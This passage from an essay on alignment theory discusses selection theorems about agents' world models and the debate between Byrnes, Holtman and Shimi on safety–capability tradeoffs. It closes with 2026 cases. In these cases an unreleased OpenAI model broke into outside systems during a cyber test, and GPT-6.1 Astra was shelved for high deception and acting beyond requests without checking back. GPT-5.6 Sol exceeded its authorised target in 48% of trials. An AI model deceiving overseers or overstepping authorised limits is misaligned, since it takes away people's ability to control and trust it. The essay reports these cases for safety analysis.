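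The assumptions about the environment are harder to relax. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the proof uses this to return the agent to the same state for each new trial. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Its bound is also weak for rare events. Irreversible actions and rare events are among the cases where an overseer would most want to know what an AI system expects to happen. The theorem further assumes that transition probabilities stay fixed, which is unlikely wherever other people or agents learn and adapt.

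### Whether recoverable information counts as structure

Shimi expected structural theorems to start from a mechanism and to allow ad hoc exceptions. The theorems of Richens and Nayebi start from a criterion, low regret, and apply to every agent that meets it. Nayebi averages over tasks and histories, not over the agents that training might produce.

These theorems need no exceptions for ad hoc agents because such agents also satisfy the conclusion. Suppose a robot looks up its first action for every goal in a printed table. If the entries are good enough, an observer can use them to work out that the lever succeeds 70% of the time. The robot then contains a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues, although no separate part of it represents the lever and it never makes a prediction. In Shimi's terms, the conclusion is a behavioural constraint, like that of the Gooder Regulator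 theorem, so his expectation about structural theorems still stands.

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth asks a more demanding question: whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states must contain a world model and a search process. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show the agent uses the model for anything, such as planning. An agent may also know a lot about its environment but plan too badly for its policy to show it.

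They do argue that a capable network must encode the model in its activations, the internal signals it computes as it runs, because these determine its policy. This argument holds for the network's responses to all goals taken together. But when the network is given a single goal, its activations have to determine only one choice, so the 70% need not appear in them at any one time.

Nayebi's memory theorem comes closer to describing an agent's internal structure, because it constrains what the agent must remember from one moment to the next, but it allows any encoding. So does Nayebi's informational modularity result, which concerns tasks that fall into separate groups. An agent with low regret must remember the distinctions that matter for each group, but it can store them all together, without separate modules. This leaves open Wentworth's conjecture that training favours modular designs.

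Experiments can look inside an agent directly. Yamin and colleagues trained small networks in a world where a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other down. The up and down controls work normally in one version of the world and are swapped in the other, so the agent has to try an arm to find out which version it is in. A network without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, compared with 75% to 88% for networks with memory.

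The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from a network's activations at the fork which version the network was in. On the first visit, before the network had any evidence, the classifier did no better than chance. On later visits it was right 97% to 100% of the time for networks with memory, and 50% of the time for the one without. Their theorem predicts this separation. The networks came from an actual training process, but the researchers had designed the world to fit the theorem's assumptions.

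Their evidence for a full model of the fork is more mixed. They trained a second program to predict the next state from the network's activations and its action. For one network with memory, always guessing the most common next state gave an error of 46%, and the program cut this to 17%. For the most successful network with memory, the error fell only from 47% to 33%, so better performance did not go with a more readable model. A successful prediction also doesn't show that the network itself uses the information, since the researchers trained the program that extracts it. Researchers test that by changing the network's internal representation of the world and checking whether its choices change to match.

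## Whether every alignment proposal must trade capability for safety

The second argument that Shimi analyzed in October 2021 is about the choices developers make when they build and use AI, rather than what training produces, which is the subject of selection theorems. Steve Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can do, saw other researchers dismiss alignment proposals for forcing a choice between safety and capability. He objected that every proposal forces such a choice somewhere.

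### Dials and the alignment tax

Byrnes pictures the tradeoff as a dial on an AGI, with more safety at one end and more capability at the other. He dislikes these dials because some people will choose the unsafe end. Some will be ambitious or competitive, and others will have sympathetic reasons, such as a dying child or a company about to lay off thousands of people. Liability insurance could in principle make them pay for the risk they impose on everyone else. But AI researchers don't have to carry it, and Byrnes doubts it would work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue, or one so new that nobody can price the risk. He therefore expects that, by default, someone will eventually lose control of an AGI.

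He gives four examples of dials:

- **Testing.** Tests before release catch some problems, but the people, money and computers they take up are not building the next model. Some testing also helps capability, because the team learns how the system is doing, so the tradeoff begins only beyond the amount that is best for capability.
- **Humans in the loop.** A system is safer if people pause it to study it and let it carry out only plans they understand. It is also slower, and it can't use a good plan that nobody can follow.
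- **Access to resources.** The internet, money and extra computers let a system do more, but they also make it more likely that a failure becomes irreversible.
- **Norms and laws.** A system that is very cautious about laws and customs is less likely to do something terrible, but it will sometimes pass up an unusual action that would have been good.

Byrnes concludes that the useful questions about a dial are how much harm it does and how to reduce that harm. He measures the harm with the *alignment tax*, a term he traces to Eliezer Yudkowsky by way of Paul Christiano, two early alignment researchers. If safety costs no capability, the tax is 0%. If people know how to build an unsafe AGI but not a safe one, the tax is infinite. If a safe system takes twelve months to build and an unsafe one takes ten, the tax is 20% of development time.

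Byrnes would reject a proposal only if an unsafe AI could do things that the safe one couldn't do even with extra time, money and computing power, and the safe AI was too limited to do superhuman research on AGI safety. The second condition matters because a limited but safe AI could help people design a better one. Byrnes's example of humans in the loop shows why he needs it. If some plans are beyond human understanding, a system that needs human approval can never use them, however much time it has, so the tax on those plans is infinite. He still wouldn't reject the proposal if people could follow the safety research.

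Byrnes wrote that among proposals that pass, a lower tax is better. Koen Holtman disagreed in the comments. He thought Byrnes assumed that selfish owners must be willing to adopt a safety measure, whereas people who work on governance want measures they can force on such owners by law or treaty. Enforcement requires detecting violations, so Holtman's main question was whether outsiders can check how someone has set the dial, and the tax on the owner was secondary.

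Byrnes added the point about outside checks to his post but didn't accept that it made the tax unimportant. He argued that governments enforce ordinary taxes, yet more people will pay a tax of 0.1% than one of 80%, even though evasion can lead to legal fees, fines and bad publicity. He also thought watertight enforcement would be especially hard for AGI, since people could do the research in a hidden basement or a secret military base. Holtman answered that they did not fundamentally disagree. He still disliked the word "tax", which people in American and British politics tend to use for things they want the government to stop doing, and he pointed out that the strictness of enforcement is also a dial.

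The two positions are compatible if compliance depends on both the burden of obeying and the chance of getting caught. They favour different safeguards when these two considerations conflict. For example, a safeguard that imposes little burden but that nobody outside a company can verify does well on Byrnes's original criterion and badly on Holtman's.

### Shimi's repair

Byrnes introduces his argument that the tradeoff is inevitable with what he calls a few examples, which Shimi found confusing. Examples are a poor way to show that something always happens, since an author can pick the ones that fit. But Shimi noticed that the four items are places where a tradeoff could arise in *any* alignment proposal, rather than examples of proposals. Anyone who builds an AGI, for instance, has to decide how long to test it and what to give it access to. The argument still has to show that at least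 one of these decisions always involves a tradeoff, and Shimi thinks Byrnes states this without really arguing for it.

To fill the gap, Shimi borrows from impossibility proofs in theoretical computer science, which show that no algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, can do a certain task. In a classic case, two generals must attack at the same time but can communicate only through messengers, who may be captured. Suppose some plan guarantees that they agree. The enemy might capture the last messenger without the sender knowing, so the plan must also work without the last message. The same reasoning removes the message before it, and so on until no messages are left and the generals can't agree on a time.

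Nancy Lynch, who surveyed a hundred impossibility proofs about networks of computers, described how researchers find them. She first tried to show that a problem already known to be unsolvable was a disguised version of the new one. If that failed, she consulted her intuition, which was wrong about half the time. She and her colleagues then tried to build an algorithm until they got stuck, and switched to trying to prove that none exists. The reason one algorithm fails may apply to every algorithm, and a gap in the proof may show how to build one that works.

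Shimi applies this by looking for counterexamples to Byrnes's claim. For him, a counterexample is a case where everyone agrees on what to do, so even the people most worried about alignment ask for no further safety measures. He sees two possible reasons for such agreement.

One objection is that the safety measures might be useless. If a model were so good at deception that no test or supervisor could catch it, more testing would reduce capability without adding any safety. Shimi answers that the people worried about this would then say not to build or release the model at all, so the tradeoff moves to that larger decision.

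The other is that everyone is completely certain the system is safe. Shimi calls this wildly improbable and knows nobody who expects it in the near future. Five years later, that still looks right. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, call for limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. On their view, safety measures that reduce capability would still be needed even if everyone were certain the AI was aligned.

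Shimi admits that nobody can prove Byrnes's claim in the near future, because nobody can formalise its terms. He roughly defines safety as concerning the worst outcomes, and capability as concerning the best or average ones. He notes that these definitions allow a single system to do well on all three. If tradeoffs are inevitable, the reason must be some fact about AI systems or the people who build them.

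He also lists ways to attack the repaired argument. A critic could show that the listed tradeoffs all come from one kind of proposal, or find a counterexample that belongs to neither class. A critic could also find a mistake in the reasoning that rules out a class, or find a real case in a class that Shimi considers empty.

### An invented test of the argument

In an invented example, testing makes a system more capable for the first four weeks, while the team finds and fixes ordinary faults. After that, the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of the fixes. Safety keeps improving until week 10, because rare and dangerous faults take longer to find. More testing helps both capability and safety before week 4 and neither after week 10, so the tradeoff exists only between weeks 4 and 10.

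Suppose also that capability peaks at 100 points in week 4, and that n weeks later it is n² points lower. The fifth week of testing then lowers capability by 1 point, and the tenth lowers it by 11. Any smooth peak is nearly flat at the top, so the first steps from it towards safety reduce capability only slightly. This supports Byrnes's advice to ask how large a tradeoff is, because even an unavoidable one may be tiny.

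Now suppose safety stops improving at week 3. Everyone can agree on four weeks of testing, whether they care more about safety or capability, so there is no longer a tradeoff. This case doesn't fit either of Shimi's classes. The tests were useful, since they found dangerous faults in the first three weeks, and nobody has to be certain that the system is safe, because it may have other faults that testing can't find.

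Shimi could widen his first class to cover cases where *further* testing is useless. He could then still give the same answer, because cautious people might want to hold back a system with hidden faults. But he would be conceding that testing need not involve a tradeoff, which leaves only the decision whether to release the system. People face that decision with any useful technology that carries some risk, so it shows little about alignment proposals in particular.

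The second class is also too narrow, because people often agree to accept a risk without being certain of safety. Passengers board aeroplanes knowing that planes sometimes crash. More inspections would make flying slightly safer and more expensive, but few people demand a different level of inspection. Shimi treats the absence of a tradeoff and agreement about what to do as the same thing, but in this example people largely agree even though a tradeoff exists.

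None of this refutes Byrnes, whose argument requires a tradeoff in only one of the four places. The tradeoff is hardest to avoid with access to resources. In Shimi's terms, giving a system another resource adds to the things it can do, so the best thing it can do can only stay the same or get better, and the worst can only stay the same or get worse. There is a tradeoff whenever a resource allows both something better and something worse than before, as internet access clearly does.

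This argument comes close to a proof, but it defines safety by the worst thing a system *could* do. If a system would never misuse the internet, giving it access makes no actual outcome worse. People would have to know this about the system before they could treat the access as adding no risk, and Shimi considers such certainty very improbable. His case therefore depends mostly on his second answer. It supports the claim that people will face a tradeoff as long as they are unsure about their systems, which is weaker than the claim that every possible AGI has one.

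### Costs that developers accepted in 2026

Developers have since run into tradeoffs in all four of the places Byrnes identified. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach its "critical" threshold for cyber capability. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources towards safety. Both steps are examples of the tradeoff Byrnes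 described under testing.

OpenAI then made some of the delay permanent. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. Under the rules OpenAI set out that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, models and their safeguards must now pass one review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company acknowledged that demanding stronger evidence slows releases, but said it also gives it more confidence to go ahead, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

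The same safeguards restrict access to resources. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web instead of live internet access. The stored copy is a good example of the effort Byrnes recommended to make a dial less harmful. The model can still practise looking things up, but it can't break into a live website, and the main loss is on tasks that need current pages or real online services. OpenAI also changes the setting by stage, letting employees use a model with access to the internet and company systems once the model has passed its review.

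OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, illustrates the tradeoff in keeping humans in the loop. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked without checking back. A model that stops to ask finishes fewer tasks on its own, so some of what made GPT-6.1 Astra more useful also made it less safe. OpenAI did not release the model, which is the option Shimi expected cautious people to choose when other measures fall short.

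Anthropic has committed to a specific waiting period in a similar tradeoff. In a passage that Reece quotes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promises that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The delay gives human researchers time to study the new model before it helps to build the next one. Amodei notes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses elsewhere in the post. A longer wait would give people more time but slow the company down more.

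For norms and laws, the clearest case is Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026. It requires Microsoft's models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, openly accepting the tradeoff that Byrnes described. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is evidence of what the company intends, not of how much the rule reduces capability.

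Sorting these measures by whether outsiders can check them, as Holtman's question suggests, gives different groups than sorting them by cost. Anyone can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but outsiders can't tell whether a training run is using the live internet, or whether Anthropic is keeping to its 14 days, unless the company lets them look.

One case seems to count against a necessary tradeoff between capability and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model was also more capable. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for its predecessor.

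This shows that safety and capability can improve together from one model to the next, but GPT-6 Astra could still have a dial, because a better design can improve both and still leave a choice between them. In the invented example, a team with better tests might reach the same safety level in six weeks instead of ten and still face a tradeoff between weeks four and six. To find a dial, researchers need to compare the same system at two settings, such as with and without a requirement to ask permission, because the training, data and safeguards all change between generations.

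The cases of costly safeguards have a similar weakness. Some of OpenAI's sacrifices may have been in its commercial interest anyway, since a model that breaks into other companies' systems is bad for business. Caution that serves this interest is like the first four weeks of testing, which help both safety and capability. Only caution beyond that is a tradeoff in Byrnes's sense, and it is rarely clear from news reports how much caution goes that far.

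Even if these are all real tradeoffs, they show only that tradeoffs occur. The examples all come from a few companies that train similar models and sell them in the same market, and Shimi told critics to look for this kind of clustering. Another approach to alignment might avoid some of these tradeoffs. For instance, a developer who could verify a model's intentions would have less reason to keep it off the internet. To show that no approach can avoid all of them, someone would still have to complete the step Shimi tried to supply and rule out every kind of counterexample, including the one in which testing stops adding safety in week 3.
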